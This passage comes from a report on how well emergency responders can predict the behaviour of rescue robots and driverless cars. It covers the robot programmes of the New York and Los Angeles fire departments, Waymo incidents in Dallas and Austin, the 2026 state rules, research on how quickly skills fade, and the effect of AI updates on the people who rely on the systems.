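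A reliability test measures how often the robot does what it should, not whether a person knows what it will do. An operator could insert every peg without knowing that the robot reverses when its radio link fails. An agency could measure both by stopping a run at a random point and asking the operator what the robot would do next if the link failed there. Because the lanes are identical each time, the examiner could then cut the link and check the answer.

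### The New York programme

The Fire Department of New York (FDNY) has drones and two four-legged Spot robots made by Boston Dynamics. *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (Captain Michael Leo, Firehouse, 2026) describes the programme as the result of a 14-year process.

The best account of the FDNY's training covers its drone pilots. *The FDNY Drone Program* (McNabb, 2023) reports that the programme had 14 members at the time. The department prefers firefighters with about ten years' service to experienced drone pilots, because it considers flying easier to teach than knowledge of how the department works. Candidates should already hold the federal certificate for commercial drone pilots. They then take a five-day course that starts with basic knowledge and a skills test based on NIST standards, then covers mission planning, indoor flying,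 live fires and thermal imaging. Afterwards they shadow an experienced pilot until they are ready to fly under that pilot's supervision.

Part of this course prepares pilots to take over when a drone's automation fails. A drone normally holds its position by satellite navigation, but tall buildings block and reflect the signals. The drone may then calculate the wrong position and fly off to correct an error that doesn't exist. New York pilots rarely need to fly indoors, but they train indoors to get used to controlling the drone by hand, so that they can take over if it starts to fly away.

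That teaches pilots how to respond to the failure, but not necessarily how to foresee it, for example by naming the street corners where the drone is most likely to go wrong. McNabb describes a test of flying ability but not of prediction.

By 2026 the department had a robotics team with a wider range of roles. *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations* (McNabb, 2026) lists an officer who interprets the incoming data and reports to the incident commander, an operator or pilot, an assistant who watches for safety, and a data specialist. This division of labour should help prevent delays like the one in Brisbane. At a steam leak near Grand Central Station, the team used drones and a four-legged robot to find the source, which helped repair crews order the right parts.

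The article doesn't give the length of the training on ground robots. Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *FDNY and NIST host 'Train the Trainer' event* (2025) describes a three-day workshop the department co-hosted for emergency agencies in the region. It began with hands-on practice with drones and ground robots. Newsday reports that the department also trains responders from Long Island and around the world.

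How much autonomous behaviour these trainees need to predict depends on how they use the robots. When the department bought its two Spots, Vision Systems Design's *FDNY to Place Two Boston Dynamics "Spot" Robots in Service* (2022) reported that firefighters would control them remotely, although the robots could work autonomously. WABC's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* (2026) says the department's devices have "remarkable autonomous capabilities". Even under remote control, a Spot can avoid obstacles and get up after a fall. Its operator should know which objects will make it change course, and other firefighters should know not to bend over a fallen robot, because it may stand up.

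Experienced users learn a robot's limits. Leo told Fire Apparatus Magazine that after a parking garage collapsed in Manhattan, the crew sent in a robot because of the danger of a second collapse. Robots usually struggle with rubble, so the crew kept this one mostly to ramps and open spaces. To make that decision, they had to predict correctly how well the robot would handle rubble, whether or not anyone had ever tested them on it.

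Mike Wall, one of the department's pilots, said in 2023 that a team can go so long without an incident that it gets "a false sense of security". He recommends "micro training", short drills on one situation that a department is likely to face. A ten-minute exercise on lost contact would suit that format.

### The Los Angeles programme

The Los Angeles City Fire Department (LAFD) trains its operators on a simpler machine, the Thermite RS3. LAFD (2020) reports that the robot sends high-definition video to its controller, and that the manufacturer helped train the first operators, who then became trainers.

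An official who led the early work told FireRescue1 that the department planned a guidance document covering operation, maintenance and training. The team would update it as they found new uses for the robot. Only trained people would operate the robot, and two members would look after it and get to know "what its personality is" and what was breaking. They would build a detailed mental model of the robot, some of which could be passed on to everyone else through the document.

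Neither account gives the length of the operators' course. A person controls the robot, so driving skill is the natural thing to test, and there is less autonomous behaviour to predict than with a Spot. But even firefighters who never operate the robot need to know what a 1,600-kilogram vehicle does when its radio link fails while it is moving towards them.

For both departments, the public descriptions are mainly about who operates the robots and how well. It is unclear from them whether anyone asks operators, commanders or other firefighters to predict what a robot will do by itself.

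### A half-day drill

The following drill and its robot are invented examples, and the drill has not been tested. It is for eight people: two operators, a commander and five firefighters who may meet the robot inside a building. Everyone receives a card with three of the robot's rules.

- After ten seconds without a signal, it reverses along its recorded path until the signal returns, and then waits for a command.
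- When it labels something "victim", it stops until the operator confirms or rejects the label.
- It refuses to enter a gap narrower than 70 centimetres, and then resumes its own search.

| Time | Exercise |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | Short briefing, then written predictions about situations the briefing didn't cover |
| 0:30–1:00 | Everyone drives the robot using only its cameras, then walks the same route |
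| 1:00–1:45 | Lost contact |
| 1:45–2:00 | Break |
| 2:00–2:35 | Wrong detection |
| 2:35–3:10 | Refused command |
| 3:10–3:40 | Full search, with people in different roles and no warning of what will happen |
| 3:40–4:00 | Debrief and a second set of written predictions |

In each of the three middle exercises, the instructor pauses the exercise at the critical moment. All eight people write down where they expect the robot to be in one minute, how sure they are and what they would do next, then watch what happens. Nobody enters the robot's path, and a safety observer holds an emergency stop throughout.

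To practise lost contact, the instructor switches off the operator's radio while the robot is searching a back room. The robot then reverses along its recorded path, so anyone who would have sent a firefighter in straight away learns that the two would have met in the corridor. On a second run, the instructor blocks that path with a barrel after the robot has passed. The card doesn't cover this, so the best answer is a low confidence rating and a decision that is safe whatever the robot does. The instructor needs to have tried the blocked run beforehand.

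To stage a wrong detection, the instructor hangs a warm coat over a chair and lays a mannequin under a blanket in the next room. The robot labels the coat "victim" and stops. If the operator is busy and doesn't respond, the robot stays there, and the commander may believe it is still searching. Once the operator rejects the label, the robot drives past the mannequin without reporting it. The commander then has to decide what to tell a crew that asks whether the room is empty.

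For the refused command, the operator orders the robot through a gap 60 centimetres wide, and the screen shows only "command rejected". The trainees write down their prediction and the likely reason for the refusal. Someone who expects the robot to wait at the gap might send a firefighter to widen it, but the robot will turn round and resume its search, possibly towards that firefighter. The instructor then explains why the robot refused, since the crew couldn't see the reason.

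The full search should sometimes contain no failure. Otherwise the crew may come to expect a failure in every drill and start overriding a robot that is working properly. The instructor marks driving and prediction separately, because a firefighter who has never held the controls may predict the robot better than a skilled driver does. A single morning can't replace a proper readiness test, because each person gets too few attempts.

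If the robot does something that contradicts its card, the instructor stops the exercise and finds out why. The card may be wrong, or the manufacturer may have changed the robot's software after the card was written. Either way, the instructor corrects the card and tells the crews who trained with the old version.

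## Driverless cars at emergency scenes

A crew in a drill knows which robot it will meet and has some of the robot's rules on a card. A police officer who finds an empty car stopped across a road may have had no warning and may have no such card. The officer's department didn't choose the car and doesn't operate it, so the officer is a bystander.

Driverless taxis are probably the largest example of robots that responders meet in this way. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week in several US cities, according to AI Directory. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with responders. NHTSA (2026) documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares,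 smoke, fire and traffic cones.

The letter gives no count, so it can't show how often driverless cars obstruct the emergency crews they meet. Dividing the known incidents by the number of rides wouldn't show this either, because most rides never pass an emergency.

### What a responder has to predict

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers the company's Jaguar taxis, is the most detailed public account of how a Waymo should behave. It describes what the engineers intended, but responders sometimes report different behavior.

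The driver of a fire engine most urgently needs to know whether a driverless car will get out of the way. Waymo designed its cars to recognise emergency vehicles by their appearance, sirens and lights, and to yield "as appropriate" whichever way the emergency vehicle is heading. If a police car behind a Waymo flashes its lights, the Waymo should pull over at a safe place and stay there. But in WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, Chief Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department complains that Waymos now frequently block access to fire stations and that "their default is to freeze".

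Stopping is a reasonable default for driverless cars on most streets. The Texas Legislature's 2025 law on driverless vehicles, *S.B. No. 2807*, requires a car to be able to reach a stable stop if its driving system fails. Outside a fire station, however, a stopped car may be worse than one that moves a little clumsily. Gopal Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, says in FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that the cars often stop when they don't recognise a situation. A fire engine driver should probably expect a Waymo in that position to stay where it is.

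An officer directing traffic also needs to know whether the car will follow hand signals. Waymo's guide says the car should respond to "customary" instructions from responders, but it doesn't list the gestures. According to WIRED, Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said that Waymos often fail to recognise or respond to officers' signals, contrary to what the company had told responders. A police official told PERF, a police research organisation, that in 2023 and 2024 cars from another company, Cruise, kept approaching officers who were directing traffic, until the officers feared for their safety. So it would be unwise to step in front of a moving driverless car and rely on a raised hand to stop it.

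Less information is available about cordons and hoses. Waymo's cars are supposed to detect temporary traffic control devices, but NHTSA found driverless cars failing to detect cones. Neither Waymo's description of what its cars detect nor NHTSA's list of failures mentions fire hoses. Until a company demonstrates that its car stops for a hose lying across the road, crews should assume that the car may not stop.

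Responders need a car to stay still while they lean into it or treat a passenger. A Waymo will not drive itself if a door is open, the car is in Park, the parking brake is on or an airbag has deployed. The simplest option for responders is to open a door, which they should keep open until somebody has turned the car off or cut its 12-volt supply. The car could still roll, so the guide also recommends wheel chocks. If the doors are locked, responders can ask Waymo to unlock them remotely, or break a window if they need to get in immediately.

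The open-door rule can also hinder responders. If an officer opens the door to investigate and leaves it open, the car will not drive itself away, however long the officer waits.

The procedure for moving the car manually is the hardest part to guess. The gear selector, parking brake and start button don't respond while the car is in autonomous mode. A responder has to phone Waymo's hotline or press one of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel, then identify themselves and ask the staff to authorise manual mode. The staff may ask for proof of identity. If the responder can then change gear, the car is in manual mode. The guide allows responders to move the car by other "appropriate means" in an emergency, for instance if they can't reach Waymo, though this will probably damage its sensors.

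### Three and a half minutes in Dallas

On 28 May 2026 a gas explosion destroyed much of an apartment building in the Oak Cliff neighbourhood of Dallas, killing three people and injuring at least five. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) uses body camera footage to describe what happened when Jonathan Banda, a Dallas County deputy constable, found an empty Waymo sideways in a nearby street. The following sequence is based on that article and the FOX report.

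1. Banda told the car several times to go forward, and reached in to take hold of the steering wheel.
2. He pressed a button for rider support, and the car connected him to an assistant, who spoke through its speakers.
3. Banda explained that there was a fire around the corner and asked the assistant to move the car. The assistant replied, "One second."
4. The car stood still for more than 30 seconds. The assistant then said that the system seemed to be having a problem.
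5. Banda offered to drive the car himself. The assistant first asked for his agency and badge number.
6. The assistant released the car, and Banda drove it out of the street.

The car occupied Banda for about three and a half minutes, though it did not necessarily delay any firefighters for that long. Banda told FOX 4, the Dallas station that first obtained the video, that he could hear sirens and that another engine was bringing hoses down the street when the assistant released the car. Neither report says that an engine had to wait.

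Waymo disputes that the car was blocking the road. It says the car was making a three-point turn to leave, as other vehicles were doing, and had paused to let traffic pass when Banda approached. It also says other vehicles continued to pass unimpeded. FOX describes the route as partially blocked. Both accounts could be true, because a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine. Nothing in these accounts shows that the car made the fire worse or caused a death. KRLD's *Dallas deputy constable manually moves Waymo to aid fire trucks* reports no injuries from the encounter itself.

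The reports don't say what training, if any, Banda had. Waymo had opened its Dallas service in February, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Banda worked for the county, so training for the city's police and firefighters might not have reached him. A trained officer might also shout at a car while a building burned around the corner, so Banda's telling the car to "go forward" isn't good evidence that he didn't know how it worked.

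Responders in Austin had resolved an incident faster three months earlier. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that a Waymo picking up a passenger blocked an ambulance on its way to the shooting, which the company and the ambulance service both confirmed. A police officer took control of the car and drove it into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). City officials said their responders are trained to deal with driverless cars and had followed the established procedure.

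The Austin case suggests that preparation can save time, but the comparison with Dallas is weak. Austin's minute and a half is counted from the officer's arrival, while the Dallas figure covers the whole encounter, including a reported system problem. Nobody knows how quickly Banda would have moved the Austin car.

### What the companies teach

Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person at over 150 agencies. Its outreach staff usually demonstrate the cars to local police, fire and ambulance crews before the service opens to the public. The company also offers a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association, which describes it as a supplement to the in-person training.

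The course has three modules, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. One explains how to identify a Waymo, where the cars operate and how they behave around police and emergencies. Another covers how to approach and interact with them. The third covers safety procedures, such as freeing passengers and disconnecting the battery. Responders can then take a quiz and download a certificate. *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles*, whose writer tried most of the course, reports that it takes about half an hour and also covers officers directing traffic by hand.

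Departments pass on some of this information themselves. A bulletin from the Culver City Police Department (2024) in California gives officers Waymo's hotline number and the steps for switching the car to manual mode, in nearly the same words as the company's guide. This helps officers move a car, but they would also benefit from knowing when other departments have seen the cars ignore a signal.

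The figure of 35,000 is the number of people who attended training. Waymo doesn't say how well they could predict the car afterwards, or what share of each city's responders they make up. That share matters because the first people to arrive can't wait for a trained colleague. Banda and one other deputy were among the first officers at the Dallas explosion. If a company has trained a quarter of a county's officers and two officers arrive first, there is a 56 per cent chance that neither has been trained (0.75² ≈ 0.56), assuming that one being trained doesn't make the other more or less likely to be.

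Responders may also have to learn about more than one company's vehicles. The Texas Department of Public Safety's web page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 separate plans for responders from 16 companies, some for lorries and some for taxis. To check whether a car is still in autonomous mode, Zoox's plan for its test cars (2025) tells responders to look for a letter "A" on the display, whereas on a Waymo they would try to change gear. In September 2026, Leh (2026) reported in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* that Austin's crews had just completed training on another vehicle, the Cybercab.

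Few officers will remember 18 procedures, so it would be more realistic to teach everyone a short routine, such as staying out of the car's path, opening a door if the car needs to stay still, and finding the hotline number. Dispatchers could keep the detailed plans and read out the right one over the radio. The routine would work better if the companies agreed on common controls, because opening a door immobilises a Waymo but might not immobilise every other vehicle.

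The people who answer the hotline are also unlikely to be equally well prepared. Senator Edward Markey investigated the remote staff of driverless car companies and reported in a letter to NHTSA that standards and qualifications vary widely between companies (Markey, 2026).

### Duties in California and Texas

California and Texas both updated their rules in 2026, but California requires much more of companies during an emergency. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the rules the department adopted on 28 April. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Texas's requirements come mainly from S.B. 2807, which the state began to enforce on 28 May.

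| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for responders | A plan, which the company must update every year | A plan covering how to contact the company, remove and tow the vehicle, and tell whether it is driving itself |
| Answering a responder | Within 30 seconds | A specialist must be available while the vehicle is operating; the statute sets no deadline |
| Moving the vehicle | Responders must have access to a manual override | The plan must explain safe removal from the road |
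| Clearing an area | Officials can order driverless vehicles out of a zone | The statute has no equivalent |
| Training | Companies must support responder training | The statute has no equivalent |

California's two time limits still allow delays. A company must answer a responder within 30 seconds, but Banda waited more than half a minute after the Dallas assistant had answered. A company could meet that limit and still take three and a half minutes to get a car out of the road.

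The other limit gives the company two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area once an official declares it an emergency zone. In its explanation of the rules, the California DMV describes this as a duty to "issue direction" to the fleet, so the cars themselves may take longer to leave. Declaring a zone should help at a large fire that lasts for hours. It would help less in the first minutes after an unexpected explosion, before anyone has had time to declare one, and it can't free a car that is already stuck.

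Texas relies more on paperwork filed before the cars operate. A company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver must have state authorisation and have filed its plan for responders. Operating without either is a criminal offence, with each day counted separately. These requirements became enforceable on 28 May, the day of the Dallas explosion, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

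Police in Texas can cite the company for traffic violations, but the state can restrict or suspend its authorisation over unsafe driving only if the driving has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) explains that such injury includes a substantial risk of death. A car that held up an ambulance might meet this threshold, but one that occupied an officer for three minutes probably wouldn't. The statute also forbids cities to regulate driverless vehicles, so Dallas couldn't impose California's 30-second limit on its own.

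California's department has broader powers and can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it. Police can also issue notices for traffic violations, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech.

### What fire services are asking for

Some responders want changes to the cars before they will accept more of them. Z100 Portland's *Firefighter Concerns Over Waymo* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Portland Firefighter's Association had written to city officials in Oregon while Waymo was still preparing to launch there. The association wants the vehicles to recognise emergency zones before they drive autonomously, and to yield to approaching emergency vehicles. It also wants firefighters trained to secure and disable a car. The first two requests are for Waymo's engineers, and training firefighters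 would not satisfy them. The station reported no reply from the company.

Salvatore Cassano, a former commissioner of the New York fire department, has asked the governor and legislature to keep driverless cars off the state's streets. FireRescue1's *Former FDNY commissioner urges N.Y. to block driverless cars over safety fears* (2026) reports that he made the request because of warnings about interference at emergency scenes elsewhere.

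Officials in San Francisco and Austin think the problem has become worse after a period of improvement, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. If they are right, an officer's experience with last year's cars could be misleading. But they may be seeing more incidents only because more cars are on the road, and their comments don't include the figures needed to tell these explanations apart.

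Waymo has responded to such complaints by saying that it values responders' feedback and has trained more than 35,000 of them. After Dallas, it again promised to give responders the "tools, training, and information they need". That helps firefighters who want to know how to disable a car, but it does little for a fire chief whose engines can't leave the station.

A survey by the University of California, Berkeley, may show how common these experiences are, but the researchers have not yet published results. FireRescue1's *Survey asks fire, EMS and police* (2026) announced the survey on 24 November and suggested that the results could help shape vehicle design and policy. The survey is anonymous and takes five to eight minutes, according to Cedar News' *What's it like to respond around autonomous vehicles?* (2026).

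### Which failures training could have prevented

Most of the reported failures began with the car.

| Failure | Most likely source | What responder training could do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymos freeze outside San Francisco fire stations | Vehicle behaviour | Help crews move a car sooner |
| Cars miss cones, flares or flashing lights | Vehicle behaviour | Teach crews not to rely on them for protection |
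| Waymos ignore hand signals in Austin | Vehicle behaviour, and inaccurate information from the company | Correct what officers expect |
| A Waymo blocks an ambulance in Austin | Vehicle behaviour | Shorten the delay, as it may have done |
| A Waymo stands sideways in a Dallas street | Vehicle behaviour, though Waymo disputes the blockage | Nothing |
| The Dallas assistant can't move the car | Remote support, or a fault in the car's system | Prompt the officer to ask for manual mode sooner |
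| Banda spends time talking to the car, then has to identify himself | Possibly responder knowledge | Perhaps save some seconds |

Hand signals are an unusual case because training may have made officers' predictions worse. If White is right, officers learned from Waymo that its cars would follow their signals, and some presumably relied on that. Better training would teach officers how often the cars follow each common gesture, in daylight and in the dark, and what to do when a car doesn't respond.

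The request for a badge number is harder to classify. Waymo's guide warns responders that they may have to verify their identity, so an officer who had read it could have given an agency and badge number as soon as the assistant answered. But Waymo also chose to require this while a building was burning nearby. The company has good reason to check, since otherwise anyone could pretend to be a police officer and drive off in one of its cars. It could keep that protection and lose less time by verifying officers through their dispatcher or letting them register before an emergency.

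NHTSA puts the responsibility mainly on developers. In its letter, the agency calls a car's inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejects the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases. Holding developers mainly responsible seems right when cars drive past flares or stop in front of a fire station, because even a responder's perfect prediction of the failure doesn't get the car out of the way.

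Police and fire departments could learn more about incidents like the one in Dallas by recording when a responder reaches the car, when the responder first tries to call the company, when remote staff answer, when they release the car, and when it is out of the road. The time of the first call attempt would help show whether a long gap before staff answered arose because the responder didn't know whom to contact or because the company was slow to answer. A long gap between the answer and the release would usually point to a problem with the company's staff or software. If most of the delay occurred then, another training session for the officers would do little to shorten it.

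## Where training before use stops working

Even well-trained responders can wrongly predict what a robot will do. A firefighter may learn in March that a robot reverses along its path when it loses its signal, and forget this by November. Or the firefighter may remember it, but a software update may have changed the robot's behavior. More practice would solve the problem of forgetting, but not the problem of outdated knowledge.

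### How quickly people forget

No published study appears to have measured how quickly responders forget a robot's behaviour, so the best evidence comes from other skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without practice, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month. People lost half the accuracy they had gained from training in about six and a half months, and half the speed in about 13 months.

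*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind this analysis, predicts how much accuracy people lose over longer periods. The last column below converts these predictions into percentile ranks, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A person of average skill starts at about the 50th percentile.

| Time without practice | Predicted loss of accuracy, in standard deviations | Rank from the bottom among 100 newly trained people |
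|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.48 | 32nd |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 24th |
| 12 months | 1.18 | 12th |
| 24 months | 2.12 | 2nd |

The figures in the table are averages, and time without practice accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation between results. Accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and more slowly when people used the skill occasionally. A crew that uses its robot every few weeks should therefore do better than the averages in the table.

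Predicting what a robot will do is a mental skill rather than a movement skill, and Tatel left out tests in which people only described or recognised the right action. An older analysis, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), included mental tasks such as problem solving and decision making. Performance declined more on these than on physical tasks, by 1.15 standard deviations compared with 0.75. Most of the results came from laboratories.

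*Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge* covers 57 staff in a children's hospital department. Straight after training, 63 per cent could perform good one-person cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), but only 16 per cent could six months later. Their average score on a knowledge test fell much less, from 83 to 76 per cent. Perhaps people remember facts fairly well but get worse at using them. If so, a firefighter might still be able to recite the rule for lost contact after six months, but take too long to work out where the robot will be.

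People may remember simple actions longest. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training* (Onbasilar, von Groote and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 studies of schoolchildren. Their chest compressions had worsened after six to eight months, but in the randomised trials the share who remembered to call an ambulance fell only from 78 to 75 per cent. Schoolchildren differ from firefighters, but the result is a reason to give people who rarely meet a robot one simple instruction, such as where to find its stop button.

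### Refreshers and crews that change

Regular practice slows forgetting. The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), its guidelines on teaching resuscitation, reports that CPR skills often decline within three months and recommends short booster sessions after a long course. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) describes a trial in which 167 people practised at different intervals for a year. Each session consisted of up to three two-minute attempts with feedback.

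| Time between sessions | People who performed excellent CPR after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice took little more than an hour over the year and worked much better than the other schedules, but four in ten people who practised monthly still fell short of the standard. The difference between practising every three months and every six was small, and Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, also found no difference between those two intervals.

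A fire service could copy this with a ten-minute drill each month on one rare situation, starting with lost contact. CPR is the same every time, but a robot's behaviour depends on the situation. The instructor should therefore change the building or the fault each month, or the crew may memorise the drill without learning to predict the robot.

Attendance could be a problem. The American Heart Association cites a study in which people were less likely to attend booster sessions when these were more frequent, and many fire crews already have little time. The National Volunteer Fire Council's *Volunteer Fire Service Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 635,100 volunteers among 1,018,100 US firefighters, or 62 per cent. It lists more rigorous training requirements among the reasons departments struggle to recruit. The National Fire Protection Association's podcast *The Volunteer Crisis* reports that the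 number of volunteers has fallen by nearly 200,000, or almost 25 per cent, since 2008, while calls have risen by about 70 per cent.

Those figures don't show how many people join and leave each year, but even moderate turnover would leave many crews with an untrained member. Suppose a department trains everyone in January and replaces 15 per cent of its members by December. A crew of four then has a 48 per cent chance of including at least one person who missed the training (1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.48). Refreshers don't help someone who never had the first lesson, so new members need it when they join rather than at the next annual training day.

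### Rules that are too hard to learn

Some robots may follow rules too complicated for a crew to learn. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested what makes a program predictable, using 1,250 people and 25 programs that ranked political posts on a social media feed. The study did not involve robots or dangerous situations.

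The researchers argue that people can predict a program only if its rule meets three conditions.

- **Available:** the idea behind the rule comes readily to mind. People looking at a feed think of likes, but not of how many commas a post contains.
- **Compact:** people can treat the rule as a single idea. A rule that mixes likes, punctuation and political tone fails this condition.
- **Aligned:** the program applies the idea as the person would. A program that tries to detect caring posts but often gets them wrong is not aligned.

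Without being told the rule, each participant looked at a feed that one program had ranked. They then practised, with feedback, predicting which of two posts the program would rank higher, and took a test without feedback.

People predicted correctly 85 per cent of the time when the rule met all three conditions and 54 per cent of the time when it didn't. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The amount of computing behind the rule mattered much less. People did well with two programs that used the large language model GPT-4o to judge how factual or well written a post was, but poorly with one that measured what proportion of a post's punctuation was commas.

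The researchers also compared people's descriptions of the rule with the actual rule. They report a close or complete match for 61 per cent of people when the rule met all three conditions, and for under 1 per cent otherwise. However, their counts suggest about 50 per cent instead of 61, since 125 people matched across five groups averaging 50 people each. People whose description matched completely got 97.5 per cent of their predictions right.

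Most of the difficulty was in finding the rule rather than using it. This is encouraging for instructors because they can tell people the rule, though doing so doesn't solve every problem.

| Condition the robot fails | Example | What an instructor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Available | It turns back when its motors get hot, which nobody outside can see | State the rule |
| Compact | Six yes-or-no facts decide whether it turns back | Teach only the few combinations that could hurt someone |
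| Aligned | It stops for "victims", but takes a warm coat for one | Show typical mistakes, though some will still surprise the crew |

When a robot's behavior depends on six yes-or-no facts, there are 64 combinations, far too many to learn in a morning. If an instructor can't reduce them to a few that matter, the crew should treat the robot as unpredictable and stay out of its way.

Real robots would probably be harder to predict than these programs. Popowski and colleagues tested people on pairs of posts that the program ranked very differently, so few of the comparisons were close. They also point out that predicting a program's errors takes different knowledge from predicting its normal behaviour, and a rescue crew needs to predict both.

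### Disasters outside the training examples

A crew can pass every test in a training building and still be wrong about the rule a robot follows. In the feed experiment, two people had to predict a program that ranked posts by how often they used words such as "I" and "we". They thought it ranked posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old, yet their predictions were nearly perfect because the two rules happened to give matching results on the posts they saw. On another set of posts, their predictions could have been much less accurate.

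A crew could learn the wrong rule about a robot in training. Suppose the dark doorways in a training building all lead to stairs, and the robot avoids stairs. The crew might conclude that it avoids the dark. After an earthquake cuts the power, every doorway is dark, and the robot drives through one that the crew expected it to avoid. An instructor can prevent this particular mistake by lighting the stairs, but can't anticipate every such mistake because disasters differ greatly, as Robin Murphy's group found.

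Skills also carry over poorly to unfamiliar conditions. In the analysis by Arthur and colleagues, people's performance fell by about 2.1 standard deviations when they were later tested in conditions different from their training, compared with about 0.9 when the conditions were similar. The larger figure comes from only four results, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Still, the gap is a good reason to hold drills in several buildings and to hold some drills at night.

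The robot may also face a situation that is new to it. An engineer who has written a rule by hand can work out what it implies for a flooded stairwell, but a robot that runs on a large learned model may have no such rule. Its behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit examples. If none of those examples showed a flooded stairwell, the developers may not know what the robot will do in one until they try it.

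The feed experiment suggests that people can still predict some learned models. They predicted the GPT-4o rankings because they and the model applied "factual" in much the same way. A robot told to look for people might be just as predictable in an ordinary office. But in a collapsed one, what the robot classifies as a person may no longer match what the crew would, for instance when someone is lying under grey dust with only an arm showing.

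The kitchen experiment by Sheidlower and colleagues is closer to this problem because it used robots that run on such models. Although the kitchens were in good order, people predicted the results poorly even when they could see the robots' real success rates.

Developers can partly solve this by adding a simple, fixed program that can override the learned model. For example, the program could cut the motors whenever anything comes within a metre of the robot. The crew still couldn't predict the robot's route, but they could predict when its motors would cut out, as long as the distance sensor works in smoke and dust.

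Instructors can also give crews a list of the conditions in which the robot has been tested. If the list includes smoke but not standing water, a crew at a flooded building knows that its predictions about the robot are little better than guesses. The crew can then choose a plan that is safe whatever the robot does, such as keeping people out of the robot's corridor.

### When an update makes a correct belief wrong

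Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe how updating an AI to a more accurate version can make the team using it perform worse. In their example, a doctor uses an AI that predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may keep trusting it about them and make wrong decisions.

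Suppose a search robot reports whether anyone is in each of 100 rooms, 20 smoky and 80 clear. The crew knows the robot makes mistakes in smoke, so they check every smoky room themselves and trust the robot in the clear ones.

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 20 smoky rooms | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Errors in 80 clear rooms | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Errors the crew fails to catch | 0 | 5 | 0 |

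Both updates halve the number of errors. But after update A, the errors occur in rooms that nobody checks, while the crew wastes time checking smoky rooms where the robot is now always right. After update B, the robot makes five of the old errors and no new ones, so the crew's habits still work.

Bansal and colleagues call an update like B compatible. They measure compatibility by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

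*C* = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Update B scores 90/90 = 1, and update A scores 85/90, or about 0.94. Despite update A's high score, each of its five new errors could mean that the robot missed a survivor. The score counts all new errors equally, so a fire service also needs to know where they occur.

The researchers tested the idea in the factory game they had used to study error patterns. Halfway through 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. Players did better after a compatible update, but after an incompatible one they did worse than players whose AI had not improved, because they had to learn the updated AI's mistakes again.

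Ordinary training methods don't prevent this. The researchers used 25 times as many examples to retrain programs that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. The programs improved, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

Developers can make updates more compatible by training the new version to avoid errors the old one didn't make. The researchers' method multiplies the penalty for such an error by 1 + λ, so with λ = 2 it counts three times as much as an error the old version also made. Raising λ a little improved compatibility with hardly any loss of accuracy, but improving compatibility further did reduce accuracy. A follow-up paper, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), tried to improve this trade-off by adapting updates to each user. That would suit a doctor with her own software better than a robot that three shifts share.

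If an update can't be fully compatible, the crew needs a notice that describes the robot's new behaviour. A notice for update A should read, "The robot now works in smoke, but it misses people under blankets, which it used to find. Check beds and sofas by hand." A notice that reads "Version 4.2 improves victim detection" is useless to them. The manufacturer has to run both versions on the same test cases to identify such changes, and the department should not install the update until every shift has read the notice.

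Crews are unlikely to spot such a change by themselves, as Schuff and colleagues' experiment with an erratic program suggests.

### Why first beliefs last

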